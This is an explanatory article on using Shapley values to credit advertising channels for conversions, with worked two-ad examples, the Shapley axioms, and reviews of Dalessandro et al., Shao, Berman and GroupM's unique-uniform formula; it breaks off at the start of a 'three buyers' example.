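# Shapley-value attribution of revenue to earlier steps in a customer journey, and the counterfactual question it answers

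## Dividing revenue among earlier steps, and the Shapley value

Marketing attribution divides the credit for a sale among the contacts the customer had with the seller before buying. A shopper may watch a video ad on Monday, open an email on Wednesday, then click a search ad on Friday and order a pair of shoes. Each recorded contact is a step, or "touchpoint", and one person's steps in order form a journey, which may or may not end in a purchase. The conversion is the outcome for which the seller assigns credit, usually the purchase. Sellers also group steps of one kind, such as search ads or emails, into a channel and credit the channel as a whole.

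As Lewis, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution*, advertisers use these credits to decide which parts of a campaign to expand and which to drop. A bad division therefore misdirects their spending. Last-touch attribution, a simple rule, gives all the credit to the last step before the conversion. Wang, Zhang and Yuan (2017), in *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting*, called it the most widely adopted rule in display advertising and listed alternatives. One gives all the credit to the first step, another gives every step an equal share, and "time decay" gives larger shares to steps closer to the purchase, for instance 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent over four steps. People choose all these rules from experience or taste, before looking at any data.

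Sellers of advertising can exploit such conventions. Under last-touch attribution, they can profit by showing cheap ads to as many people as possible, because some of those people will buy anyway and the last recorded ad gets the credit. Wang and colleagues report that the trade calls this "cookie bombing".

A firm deciding whether to keep paying for a step needs to know whether a purchase would have happened without it. This is a counterfactual question, one about what would have happened under different conditions. Some purchases would happen without advertising. The revenue a firm can expect with none of the credited steps present is the baseline, and the revenue above it, which the steps caused, is incremental revenue. Last-touch attribution does not distinguish between the two. Many firms and researchers have turned instead to the Shapley value, a rule the mathematician Lloyd Shapley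 published in 1953 for dividing what people produce together among them.

### Two ads and four revenue figures

Suppose a shop runs two ads, A and B, and customers who see both always see A first. A might be a video that introduces a shoe, and B a search ad for it. The shop knows how much 100 similar users spend with neither ad, only A, only B, and both. Each purchase brings in one dollar, so the revenue figures also give the number of buyers. In the first case below, the ads help each other. In the second, either ad alone brings in as much revenue as both together.

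| Ads that the 100 users see | Revenue when the ads help each other | Revenue when either ad suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 20 | 60 |
| B only | 30 | 60 |
| Both, A before B | 60 | 60 |

In the first case, both ads run and B is the last step in every journey, so last-touch attribution gives B all 60. That includes the 10 that would have come in with no advertising, and A gets nothing, although revenue would drop by half if the shop withdrew A.

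One fix is to credit each ad with the revenue the shop loses when it removes that ad and changes nothing else. This is the leave-one-out effect, which is 60 − 30 = 30 for A and 60 − 20 = 40 for B. The two effects add up to 70, but the ads together brought in only 50 above the baseline. A adds 10 by itself and B adds 20 by itself, so the other 20 is an interaction effect, revenue that the ads produce only together. The shop loses this 20 whichever ad it removes, so both leave-one-out effects include it and their sum is 20 too high.

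*The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case of this, in which a group's total is 1 when everyone is present and 0 when anyone is missing. Removing any one member reduces the total from 1 to 0, so with five members the leave-one-out effects add up to five times the total.

The second case fails in the other direction. Revenue stays at 60 if the shop removes either A or B alone, so both leave-one-out effects are zero, yet the shop would lose 50 by removing both. *Cooperative Games* (Serrano, 2007) describes a three-player voting game with the same problem, in which any two votes carry the decision. When all three vote together, any one of them could leave without changing the result, so by this measure nobody contributed to it.

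Economists have long favoured paying people what they add at the margin. But Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, notes that these payments do not in general sum to the total. They do when effects simply add, as in an example from Lewis and colleagues. One campaign raises sales by $2,000 and another by $6,000, so a good attribution method should show the second to be three times as effective. A and B have no such fixed effects, because A's effect is 10 if B is absent and 30 if B is present.

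### The Shapley value

Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve together, starts from a list like the one in the table. The list gives the worth, v(S), of every set S of players, called a coalition. Here the players are steps or whole channels, and v(S) is the expected revenue when only the players in S are present. A player's marginal contribution to a coalition is the rise in worth when that player joins. *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising* (2018) sets up the problem this way, with the campaign as the game and the channels as its players.

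A's marginal contribution depends on which players are already there, so the Shapley value averages it over every order in which the players could join. With two ads there are two orders. If A joins first, it raises revenue from 10 to 20, a gain of 10, and B then raises it to 60, a gain of 40. If B joins first, it raises revenue from 10 to 30, a gain of 20, and A then raises it to 60, a gain of 30. Averaging gives A (10 + 30) / 2 = 20 and B (40 + 20) / 2 = 30. These sum to 50, which is all the incremental revenue, and the baseline of 10 is reported separately.

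For a set N of n steps, the Shapley value of step i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

where |S| is the number of steps in S. The fraction is the share of all n! joining orders in which precisely the steps in S come before i: the steps in S can arrange themselves in |S|! ways ahead of it, and the remaining n − |S| − 1 steps in (n − |S| − 1)! ways behind it.

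*The Shapley Value* (Narahari, 2012) gives a three-player game whose total is 300 when player 1 is present with at least one of players 2 and 3, and zero otherwise. Player 1 can be read as a video that introduces a product, and players 2 and 3 as reminder emails. Either email closes the sale, but only with someone who has seen the video. With three players, the Shapley weights are 1/3 for joining first, 1/6 for joining after one particular other player, and 1/3 for joining last. The video adds nothing if it joins first and 300 otherwise, so it gets 50 + 50 + 100 = 200. Each email adds 300 only if it joins after the video and before the other email, so it gets a sixth of 300, or 50. The leave-one-out effects are 300 for the video and 0 for each email. These happen to sum to the correct total, but they give the emails no credit even though the sale requires at least one of them.

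Game theorists usually set the worth of the empty set to zero, but a shop with baseline sales cannot. The Shapley formula still works because it uses only differences between worths, so any constant cancels. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (2026) gives the general result that the shares sum to v(N) minus the worth of the empty set. Scaling the shares of 20 and 30 up to 24 and 36 to account for all 60 would credit the ads with sales they did not cause. *Causally Driven Incremental Multi Touch Attribution Using a Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) also uses Shapley shares to divide only the incremental benefit from advertising.

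### Four axioms and one rule

Shapley wrote down four conditions, or axioms, that a division should meet and proved that averaging over orders is the only rule that meets them all.

Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole amount being divided, here the 50 of incremental revenue. A shop that pays its agencies commission on credited revenue needs this property, because under leave-one-out credit it would pay commission on 70. The name is a little misleading because, as Serrano points out, dividing everything the full group earns does not mean that the group earns the most possible. If two ads irritated people when shown together, dividing all the revenue they earned would satisfy the axiom even though the shop would do better with only one.

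Symmetry requires that two steps get equal credit if they add the same amount to every set of other steps. Credit therefore cannot depend on which agency sold the ad or what the shop calls it. When either ad alone is enough, A and B meet this condition, so the Shapley value gives them equal credit, 25 each. Last-touch attribution gives one of them 60 and the other nothing.

The null player axiom, sometimes called the dummy axiom, gives zero to a step that adds nothing to any set of steps. Cookie bombing therefore earns no credit, as long as the worth function correctly assigns no added value to the cheap ads.

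Additivity concerns two worth functions over the same steps. If the shop sells shoes and hats, an ad's share of the combined revenue must equal its share of the shoe revenue plus its share of the hat revenue. Serrano finds less moral content in this axiom than in the others and treats it as a mathematical convenience. It is still useful for dividing revenue, because without it, merging two reports could change an ad's credit.

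Narahari gives a full proof that these four axioms allow only one way to divide the revenue. The proof starts with any set D of steps and a bonus of fixed size that is paid only when every member of D is present. Steps outside D never affect the bonus, so the null player axiom gives them zero. Steps inside D are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares. Efficiency then sets each share to the bonus divided by the number of steps in D.

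Once the baseline is subtracted, every worth function can be written in exactly one way as a sum of such bonuses. A single step's bonus is what it adds alone. A larger set's bonus is whatever the set adds beyond the bonuses of all the smaller sets within it. When the ads help each other, the 50 splits into bonuses of 10 for A, 20 for B and 20 for the pair. Under the axioms, each ad gets its own bonus and half of the pair's, and additivity requires summing these, so A gets 20 and B gets 30. Bonuses can also be negative. When either ad suffices, the bonuses are 50 for A, 50 for B and −50 for the pair, so each ad gets 50 − 25 = 25.

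The averaging formula satisfies the axioms, and efficiency is the only one that isn't immediate. In any single order, each marginal contribution starts from the value the previous one reached, so together they sum to the full total minus the baseline. Their averages over all orders therefore have the same sum.

In 1985 the economist H. P. Young showed that a different set of axioms also singles out the Shapley value, and these axioms may be more persuasive for attribution. Young kept efficiency and symmetry but replaced the other two axioms with marginality, which requires a player's share to be the same in two games if the player's marginal contributions to every coalition are the same in both. Serrano calls the result "dual" to Shapley's because Young assumed marginal contributions and derived additivity, the reverse of what Shapley did.

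Under marginality, an ad's credit should depend only on what that ad adds. If B improves and brings in 15 more whether or not A is there, B alone yields 45 and the pair yields 75. A still adds 10 by itself and 30 beside B, so its Shapley value is still 20. A rule that scales the leave-one-out effects down to fit the total gives A three sevenths of 50, about 21.4, before the change and about 22.9 after it, even though what A adds has not changed.

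Young's three conditions can determine the revenue split in the two-ad example without any averaging. Excluding the baseline, ad A alone is worth 10, ad B alone is worth 20, and the two together are worth 50 because they help each other.

1. Compare a game in which A alone is worth 10, B alone nothing and the pair 30. A's marginal contributions, 10 and 30, are the same in both games, so A's share is the same in both.
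2. In that comparison game B adds nothing alone and 20 after A. B would add exactly as much in a game where the pair is worth 20 and each ad alone is worth nothing.
3. In this last game the ads are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency give each of them 10. By marginality B therefore gets 10 in the comparison game too, and efficiency leaves A with 30 − 10 = 20.
4. A's share in the original game is thus 20, and B gets the remaining 30.

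Hart also describes the potential, a function due to Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. It assigns each set of players a second number, chosen so that leave-one-out effects measured on the potential do add up to the set's worth. Only one such function exists, apart from an added constant. In the example, the potential is 10 for A, 20 for B and 40 for the pair. The leave-one-out effects are therefore 40 − 20 = 20 for A and 40 − 10 = 30 for B, which are the Shapley values and add up to the pair's worth of 50.

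### Three questions about credit

People use the word "credit" for answers to three different questions, and in the two-ad example the answers differ.

Any judgment about whether one particular purchase depended on ad A rests partly on assumption. As Lewis and colleagues stress, nobody can observe the same shopper both seeing and not seeing the same ad. When the ads help each other, 60 of the 100 users buy with both ads running and 30 buy with B alone. If A never puts anyone off, 30 of the 60 buyers needed A, but the sales records don't show which 30. If A does put some people off, more than 30 of the buyers needed it.

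A manager more often wants to know how far average revenue would fall without A. The answer is the leave-one-out effect of 30, and the shop can measure it by withholding A from a random group while it keeps showing B. (If A also changes who goes on to see B, the fall that the shop would really experience, the total effect, can be a different number.)

The Shapley value of 20 is the mean of the 30 that A adds beside B and the 10 that A would add in a campaign without B, which the shop is not running, so it answers neither of these. Hart describes the value as an a priori evaluation of a player's expected payoffs, meaning that it rates A before anyone has settled which other ads will be there. This is a defensible basis for splitting 50 between two agencies, but it can mislead badly when a manager is deciding which ads to switch off. Suppose A costs 25 per 100 users. Its Shapley value is less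 than its cost, but a manager who drops A for that reason loses 30 of revenue to save 25. When either ad is enough on its own, A's Shapley value is 25, so A looks worth keeping at a cost of 10, even though the shop could drop it and lose no revenue.

Leave-one-out effects can also mislead here, because each one describes removing only one step. A manager who dropped both ads because each had a leave-one-out effect of zero would lose 50. When the steps do not interact, the Shapley value equals the leave-one-out effect.

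### Imagined orders and assumed worths

The orders used to calculate the Shapley value are imagined orders of joining a coalition and have no connection with the order of steps in a journey. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, arranges the players at random, with every ordering equally likely, and credits each with what it adds to those ahead of it. In the shop, A always comes before B, but half the weight in A's average falls on the order in which B joins first. That term compares users who see both ads with users who see only B, and none of them sees B before A.

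The order of steps in a journey affects the Shapley value only if the worth function accounts for it. Showing B before A might bring in 45 instead of 60, but a function defined on sets has only one value for the pair. *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising* proposes a separate "ordered" Shapley value for this reason. Wang and colleagues also observe that the weights come only from counting permutations, not from the data, so a joining order that matches every real journey counts the same as one that matches none.

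All the empirical content is in v(S), which the theory takes as given. Shapley defines v(S) as the amount a coalition can be sure of winning whatever the other players do. That definition makes some sense for traders or voters, who can form coalitions, but ads cannot. For the shop, v({A}) = 20 is a claim about what 100 users would spend if they saw A and never saw B, and a shop that always runs both ads may have no such users to observe. The number of claims also grows quickly, since ten steps make 1,024 sets, including the empty one. The axioms don't test whether any of these values is correct, so a division based on a wrong worth function can still satisfy every fairness axiom.

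Wang and colleagues describe filling in the entries by averaging the outcomes of people who met each set of steps, which can introduce confounding. Confounding occurs when a hidden common cause, such as an existing wish to buy, affects both whether someone meets a step and whether they buy. Someone who has already decided on a pair of shoes searches for them, sees the search ad and buys, so the ad looks effective even if it changed nothing.

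## The 2012 proposal to credit advertising channels by Shapley value

In *Causally Motivated Attribution for Online Advertising*, Dalessandro, Stitelman and colleagues (2012) proposed dividing credit among advertising channels by Shapley value, to their knowledge for the first time. They worked at or with M6D, a New York company that sold targeted display ads. A channel meant any company that shows ads for an advertiser, such as a search engine, an ad network or a large website. They started from the effect of a single ad on a single user, not from game theory, and fell back on the Shapley value because they thought advertisers could rarely measure that effect.

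### The effect of one ad at a time

Take one user at time t. Let $W_t$ stand for everything relevant about the user just before then, including earlier searches, purchases and ads seen. Let $Y_t$ be 1 if the user buys following an ad at time t, and 0 otherwise. The effect of the ad is

$$\Psi_t = E[Y_t \mid \text{ad at } t,\ W_t = w_t] - E[Y_t \mid \text{no ad at } t,\ W_t = w_t]$$

which is the user's chance of buying with the ad minus the chance without it, given the same history. Dalessandro and colleagues add up these effects over all the ads the user saw to get the value of the campaign for that user. Adding up only the ads from channel k gives that channel's credit.

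In the shop whose two ads help each other, A reaches users who have seen neither ad and raises purchases per 100 users from 10 to 20. B reaches users who have already seen A and raises purchases from 20 to 60. The credit is therefore 10 for A and 40 for B. This assumes that the purchases A causes by itself happen before B appears. Any that happened later would be counted in both terms of B's subtraction, and neither ad would get credit for them.

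Both numbers are causal effects, but withdrawing A would lose the shop 30, while A's credit is 10. The formula compares A with no ad at the moment A appears, before B, so it leaves out how much A improves B's effect. Nothing comes after B, so B's credit of 40 equals its leave-one-out effect.

Estimating these effects from campaign records requires three assumptions. First, the ad must come before the outcome. The paper also labels this assumption SUTVA, a statistical term that usually means that one person's treatment does not affect another person's outcome. Second, the analyst must have recorded everything that influences both who sees an ad and who buys, so that there is no unmeasured confounding. Third, for every kind of user history, some users must see the ad and some must not, which statisticians call positivity.

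Dalessandro and colleagues thought confounding and a lack of positivity were highly likely to spoil the data of any campaign with many channels. Confounding arises because each channel uses private data to pick its audience, often people already likely to buy, and an analyst has little hope of collecting all those data from rival firms. Positivity fails if, say, a search engine shows an ad for a shoe to everyone who searches for that shoe, because there are no comparable searchers who didn't see it. A randomised experiment would solve both problems, but competing companies would have to coordinate which users see no ads.

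### Averaging over orders

Their fallback discards much of the journey. It keeps only the set C of channels that reached a user, and it measures the user's attributes once, before any ad. It also ignores how many ads each channel showed, on the argument that a channel that shows more effective ads will have a larger average effect anyway. Users with the same channels and the same starting attributes w form a group, and the credit of channel k in the group is

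$$V'_k = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{k\}} \omega_{S,k}\,\bigl(E[\gamma \mid S \cup \{k\}, w] - E[\gamma \mid S, w]\bigr)$$

Here γ is the number of conversions, and $\omega_{S,k}$ is the probability that exactly the channels in S come before k. The bracket is a marginal contribution, with worth measured in conversions. The analyst still has to decide which orders to average over and how to weight them.

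Dalessandro and colleagues rejected weighting each order of channels by how often it occurs in the data, because this can give one channel all the credit for a gain that two channels produce together. In their example, channels C1 and C2 achieve nothing separately but together produce a large gain, δ, and C2 always comes after C1, as a paid search ad might follow a banner. C1 therefore always joins an empty set and adds nothing, while C2 joins C1 and is credited with all of δ.

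C2 could defend this by pointing out that there would have been no sales without it, but the same is true of C1. If credit determines payment, C1 will leave or the advertiser will cut it. C2 will then produce no sales, and everyone will be worse off. Better data would not fix the problem, because the fully causal $\Psi_t$ would split the credit in the same way. Dalessandro and colleagues acknowledge that their fallback addresses incentive problems that even the full causal model leaves unsolved.

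They therefore gave every possible order the same weight, whether or not it ever occurred. That turns $\omega_{S,k}$ into the Shapley weight, and C1 and C2 each get δ/2. The table shows both weightings for the shop's two ads, where A always comes before B.

| Rule | Ads help each other: A, B | Either ad suffices: A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Last touch | 0, 60 | 0, 60 |
| Observed order | 10, 40 | 50, 0 |
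| All orders equally (Shapley) | 20, 30 | 25, 25 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 30, 40 | 0, 0 |

Observed-order weights give the whole interaction effect to the later ad. An ad therefore gets more credit by coming last if the interaction is positive, as when the ads help each other, and by coming first if it is negative, as when either ad alone is enough.

This gives channels a reason to change when their ads appear instead of improving the ads. Suppose two channels' ads help each other, channel A comes first in a fraction p of journeys, and the pair brings in 60 in either order. A's observed-order credit is then 30 − 20p. Moving from always first to always last would raise that credit from 10 to 30 without causing any extra sales. A's Shapley credit would stay at 20.

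The drawback of this protection is that the method ignores the order in which the channels actually reached the user. Dalessandro and colleagues say their method in effect assumes that all the channels reach the user at the same moment, which they call a simplification. This assumption also greatly reduces the number of effects to estimate.

Equal weights also do not guarantee that every useful channel stays. Suppose C1 and C2 together bring in 100, C1 costs 60 to run and C2 costs 20. The campaign is worth running, but Shapley payments of 50 each would drive C1 out, while a split of 70 and 30 would keep both. The example of C1 and C2 is a good argument against paying C1 nothing, but it does not single out an equal split, because the splits that keep both channels depend on costs, which the Shapley formula leaves out.

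### Gaming the record of who came last

Last-touch attribution invites manipulation more directly. Dalessandro and colleagues describe a variant of cookie bombing that uses cheap ad space "below the fold", the part of a web page that users see only if they scroll down. These ads often load last and so get the credit, even if nobody looked at them.

A channel may also be able to change the record. In many phone and shopping campaigns, the ad platforms now report click times directly to the advertiser, with no independent party in between. *Beyond Last-Click* (An, Qi and colleagues, 2025) models platforms that delay these reports to look more recent. A platform that waits too long risks reporting after the purchase and getting no credit, so each has to guess how long to wait. With two platforms whose click times follow the same distribution, the last-click rule can credit the true last click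 as little as 34 per cent of the time. If the distributions differ, the figure can approach zero.

An and colleagues propose basing each platform's credit on the other platforms' reports, provided its own report arrives before the purchase. Platforms then gain nothing by delaying their reports, and with two similar platforms the worst-case accuracy rises to 75 per cent. The accuracy measure treats the true last click as the correct answer, so it concerns honest reporting, not whether the click caused anything. Observed-order weights would have the same weakness as the last-click rule because they also rely on reported times. Shapley weights over sets of channels do not use the times, so a platform gains no credit by delaying a report that still arrives before the purchase, though it might gain credit by inventing a click.

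### Shao and Li's formula for pairs of channels

Dalessandro and colleagues also showed that a formula already in commercial use was close to theirs. Shao and Li had presented it in 2011, and Shao (2014), in *Method and Apparatus for Data-Driven Multi-Touch Attribution Determination in Multichannel Advertising Campaigns*, a patent application from the advertising company Turn, sets it out in full. For K channels, the contribution of channel k is

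$$S_k = P(Y \mid k) + \frac{1}{2(K-1)} \sum_{j \ne k} \bigl[P(Y \mid j,k) - P(Y \mid j) - P(Y \mid k)\bigr]$$

where P(Y | k) is the share of users exposed to k who convert, and P(Y | j, k) is the share among users exposed to both. The bracket is the interaction effect of a pair, and each member gets half of it. Shao justifies the equal split as the least that one can assume when the data do not suggest another. As ClickZ's *The Math Behind Multi-Touch Attribution* explains, the contributions are then scaled so that the credits for each purchase add up to 100 per cent.

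In Shapley's formula, the weight on joining an empty set is 1/K, and the weight on joining after one particular channel is 1/(K(K − 1)). If a channel adds nothing once two others are present, all the other terms are zero and the sum is (2/K)S_k. The factor 2/K is the same for every channel, so scaling removes it and the two methods give the same percentages.

For the two ads that help each other, the contributions are 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 for A and 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35 for B, or 25 and 35 purchases per 100 users. These add up to 60 rather than the incremental 50 because the formula treats the chance of buying without ads as zero, which splits the baseline of 10 purchases between the ads. Dalessandro and colleagues accept this for ordinary use, when nobody has recorded the confounders. They advise leaving w out and say that the total being divided is then all observed conversions. They call the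 result "channel importance" rather than a causal effect because the estimates will probably absorb each channel's bias in choosing its audience.

The match with the Shapley value also depends on what P(Y | k) means. The worth of channel k alone should come from users who saw only k, but Shao's formula counts everyone exposed to k. Suppose that 100 users see only A, 100 see only B and 100 see both. Then P(Y | A) is 80 out of 200, or 0.40, and P(Y | B) is 0.45. The contributions become 0.275 for A and 0.325 for B, so A's share rises from 42 to 46 per cent even though the ads' effects are unchanged.

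Shao applied the formula to a four-week campaign that a consumer software company ran in 2010, using data on 72.5 million users, over two billion ad views and 39 channels. One ad network's credit fell from 8,148 conversions under last touch to 5,567, and another's rose from 470 to 2,037. Shao suggests that cookie bombing may explain the first network's high last-touch score. Credit for search clicks hardly changed, with 17,017 conversions under last touch and 17,494 under the formula. Confounding is especially likely in search because people who click may already want to buy, and the formula does not correct for it.

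Shao's main evidence for the formula is its stability. Over 100 random samples of users, the formula's estimated contributions had an average standard deviation of 0.026, against roughly 2 for ordinary logistic regression. Part of that gap arises because the formula yields probabilities and the regression yields coefficients on a different scale. The formula also misclassified more users, 11.5 per cent against 9.1. A stable estimate can still be wrong because it attributes existing demand to an ad.

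### Fourteen simulated channels

The correct credit for each channel in a real campaign is unknown, so Dalessandro and colleagues simulated a campaign and set each channel's effectiveness themselves. The simulation had 50 million users and 14 channels. Eight channels showed ads to a broad audience, four did retargeting (showing ads to people who have already visited or bought from the advertiser's site), and two were paid search. Channels of the same kind tended to reach the same people. The table shows five of the 14 channels.

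| Channel | Chance of showing a user an ad | Conversion rate set for its ad | Last-touch conversions | Shapley conversions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, broad | 5% | 0.100% | 1,023 | 2,176 | +113% |
| 7, broad | 20% | 0.008% | 3,558 | 260 | −93% |
| 8, broad | 25% | 0.008% | 4,406 | 409 | −91% |
| 9, retargeting | 2.5% | 0.500% | 3,921 | 5,673 | +45% |
| 14, search | 0.5% | 2.000% | 5,329 | 5,045 | −5% |

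Channels 7 and 8 show a great many ads that hardly work, and Dalessandro and colleagues say that the industry might call such channels "carpet bombers". These channels also have a higher chance of coming last than the other broad channels, about 7 per cent against 0.2 per cent for channel 1. Last touch therefore gives them a lot of credit. Shapley value removes more than 90 per cent of that credit and more than doubles the credit of channel 1, whose ads are over twelve times as effective.

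The simulation is a fair test of whether the method can separate a channel's effect from its volume and position, and the method passes. But the simulation suits the method in three ways. The order of the ads doesn't affect whether a user buys, so ignoring order loses nothing. Users never buy without seeing an ad, so there are no baseline sales to mistake for the effect of advertising. And the conversion formula multiplies a user's chance of buying by 0.95 for every channel that reached them, so adding a weak ad can lower that chance. A user who sees only channel 14 buys with probability 1.90 per cent, but if channel 7 also reaches that user, the probability falls to about 1.81 per cent. Part of the credit that channel 7 loses therefore reflects harm to simulated sales that a useless ad might not cause in reality.

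A real campaign gave similar but less dramatic results. A media company advertised online subscriptions for two weeks on seven large websites, without targeting particular users. The two sites that did better under last touch than under Shapley credit were the two whose visitors were least likely to convert after seeing the ad. Position mattered little here because each site had a similar chance of being last, between 41 and 51 per cent.

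### Credit for having visited before

Dalessandro and colleagues then looked at confounding in four campaigns that M6D ran for its clients. All four included retargeting, so many of the people who saw the ads already knew the advertiser. They recorded whether each user had previously visited or bought from the client's site, and treated this earlier contact as another channel. Among users who saw ads from the same channels, its marginal contribution is the difference in conversions between those with and without earlier contact.

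Earlier contact received credit for between 38 and 73 per cent of the conversions, depending on the campaign. Dalessandro and colleagues conclude that advertisers often pay for purchases driven more by the customer's own wishes than by the ads. Adding one yes-or-no fact about each user shifted this much credit, which is the paper's strongest evidence that credit based on conversion rates can be badly wrong.

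The percentages are not estimates of how many purchases would have happened without ads. An earlier visit is mostly a sign of interest, but the method treats it as a cause of the purchase. The Shapley rule also gives the visit half the credit for any interaction with an ad, even if the purchase needed both. Earlier ads may have led to some of the visits, and those ads lose credit as a result. Other signs of interest, such as searches for the product or visits to a competitor, were not recorded, so the ads still get credit for any purchases those signs would explain.

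### What credit does to bidding

The case for equal weights depends on how channels and advertisers will respond to credit, and Dalessandro and colleagues left the long-run outcome to later work. Berman's *Beyond the Last Touch* (2018) examines part of it with a game-theoretic model. In the model, one "global" advertiser buys ads from two publishers, and at each it bids against a local advertiser that buys only there. The highest bidder shows the ad and pays the second-highest bid. One publisher is more popular than the other, and a consumer may visit both, in either order.

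A consumer who sees the global advertiser's ad once buys with probability γ. A second ad from the same advertiser leads to a purchase with probability γ(1 + d). Berman's main results are for negative d, when a second ad does less than the first. In the shop where either ad suffices, d = −1. The main results don't cover ads that help each other, like C1 and C2.

Publishers receive the auction price, not the revenue credited to them. The advertiser uses that credit to set its bids, choosing for each publisher the bid that maximises credited revenue minus the cost of the ads there. Because purchases can follow either ad, last touch credits the first publisher with all the purchases made straight after its ad, and the second with the purchases its own ad then adds. In this model, last touch is the same as observed-order weighting.

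Last touch therefore over-rewards showing ads here. An extra ad at the first publisher takes some sales away from the second, but the loss appears only in the second publisher's credit. The advertiser therefore bids the full value of a first ad at the first publisher, and buys more ads than would maximise its profit. With diminishing returns, last touch favours publishers early in the journey, contrary to the common belief that it favours late ones. Observed-order weights similarly favour A when either ad is enough.

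Shapley credit splits the loss equally between the publishers, so the advertiser takes only half of it into account when bidding at each. To account for all of it, the advertiser would have to credit each publisher with its leave-one-out effect. That rule leads to the best possible bids in this model, but its credits do not add up to total revenue. Berman connects the problem to a 1982 result by the economist Bengt Holmström, that no rule dividing a team's entire output among its members gives them all the right incentives. Requiring credits to sum to the total makes the Shapley value attractive for sharing out revenue, but also prevents it from guiding bids correctly.

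Berman proves that Shapley credit gives the advertiser more profit than either last touch or no attribution if consumers visit the less popular publisher rarely enough. Last touch is never the best of the three. The table applies Berman's formulas to a case where consumers visit the popular publisher with probability 0.8, a second ad is half as effective as the first, and the advertiser's value for a purchase is the highest the model allows. It gives the advertiser's profit as a percentage of what the advertiser could earn if it knew which publisher was popular and which came first.

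| Rule | Less popular publisher visited by 5% | Less popular publisher visited by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| No attribution | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Last touch | 99.5% | 97.0% |
| Shapley value | 99.8% | 98.4% |

Without attribution, the advertiser bids the same at both publishers because it cannot tell them apart. Attribution helps the advertiser distinguish them, but also makes it treat them as rivals and partly ignore how their ads affect each other. The added information makes up for this when the publishers are very different, but not when they are similar, because the advertiser then learns little. Berman also states that Shapley credit always beats no attribution if the value of a purchase is below a certain limit. The right-hand column is a counterexample, and the claim cannot hold for equally popular publishers, because the single bid the advertiser makes without attribution is then already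 the best one.

The differences can be larger in extreme cases. At worst, last touch and Shapley credit each earn 87.5 per cent of the ideal profit, and using no attribution earns about 89 per cent.

Moving from last touch to Shapley credit lowers the average price that the global advertiser pays for an ad. It reduces the first publisher's revenue and raises the second's, and Berman finds that the advertiser's gains come at the expense of publishers' total profits. Ads also go less often to the advertiser for whom they are worth most. Berman measures this by the total revenue of all the advertisers as a share of the maximum possible. In the worst case, that share is 94.3 per cent under Shapley credit, 94.5 under last touch and 95.4 with no attribution. With milder diminishing returns, it exceeds 99 per cent under all the methods, so the main effect is to move money from publishers to advertisers.

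Dalessandro and colleagues were worried about channels whose income depends on the credit they receive. Berman (2013), a preliminary version of *Beyond the Last Touch*, comes closer to that situation. In its model, two publishers choose how many ads to show and receive a commission on sales. If each gets a fixed share of every sale, both show too few ads, because each profits from the other's ads. Under last-touch attribution, they compete for the commission and so show more.

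If each ad adds the same amount to sales and everyone who buys does so because of the ads, the advertiser's profit in Berman's units is 0.25 with fixed shares and 0.5 with Shapley credit. With last touch it is 0.86, if the publishers are fairly uncertain about whose ad will be last. Under these assumptions, last touch earns the advertiser more than Shapley credit whenever it leads to a stable outcome. If the publishers can predict too well whose ad will be last, they compete so fiercely that there is no stable outcome, and Shapley credit has the advantage.

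The ranking changes again when some people would buy without seeing an ad. Publishers then have a reason to show ads to those people and collect commission on their purchases. Berman proposes withholding ads from a random group to measure this baseline, subtracting it, and dividing the remainder among publishers according to their Shapley values. Under this scheme, a publisher earns nothing from customers who would have bought anyway.

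Berman also analysed a British car-rental campaign in which eight publishers showed over 40 million ads to 13.4 million people, of whom 6,030 rented a car. Last touch had credited every rental to a publisher. A modified Shapley calculation moved more than 1,000 of them to the baseline, and several publishers lost much of their credit. The advertiser shifted its budget accordingly, and Berman reports that its cost per customer fell significantly. However, the publishers chose whom to show ads to, and the campaign did not withhold ads at random, so this estimate of the baseline could be biased in ways that the experiment Berman recommends would guard against.

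## GroupM's formula, which uses only users who bought

The 2012 method compares conversion rates, so it needs records of people who saw ads and did not buy. *Shapley Value Methods for Attribution Modeling in Online Advertising* does not need those records. Kaifeng Zhao, Seyed Hanif Mahboobi and Saeed Bagheri wrote the paper at GroupM, which plans and buys advertising for brands, and their data covered only buyers' journeys.

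They sort the buyers by the channels they met. Let R(S) be the revenue from buyers who met every channel in S and no other. The worth of a set is then

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} R(T)$$

which is the revenue from buyers whose channels all lie in S. Someone who met a video and a search ad before buying counts towards the set {video, search} and towards every larger set that contains it, but not towards {video} or {search}. The worth of the full set is all the recorded revenue.

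### Why each buyer's revenue splits equally

With this worth function the Shapley formula shrinks to something very simple.

1. Let channel j join a set S. The new worth, v(S ∪ {j}), adds up R(T) for every T inside S ∪ {j}. The sets T without j were already in v(S), so they cancel, and j's marginal contribution is the sum of R(T) over the sets T that do contain j.
2. Pick one such set T and follow its revenue through a joining order. R(T) enters the worth only when the last member of T joins, and that member's marginal contribution includes all of it.
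3. Every joining order has the same weight, so each member of T comes last among them in the same share of orders, 1/|T|. Channels outside T make no difference to this.
4. Adding up over all the sets that contain j gives

$$\phi_j = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{R(T)}{|T|}$$

Zhao and colleagues derive the weight 1/|T| by summing the original Shapley weights with an identity for binomial coefficients. *Some game theoretic marketing attribution models* (Molina, Tejada and Weiss, 2020) gives a shorter proof, which uses the bonuses from the uniqueness proof for the four axioms. Game theorists call these bonuses Harsanyi dividends. The Shapley value shares each one equally among the members of its set, as *Fair Indivisible Payoffs through Shapley Value* (2025) also explains. In GroupM's game, the bonus of each set T is R(T).

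The formula divides each buyer's revenue equally among the distinct channels that buyer met. It differs from the industry's existing rule, which gives every step an equal share, only in counting each channel once however many ads it showed. For this reason it is also called "unique-uniform", and *Shapley Meets Uniform* includes an adjusted version of it.

### Three buyers

Suppose a shop has three buyers and three channels.

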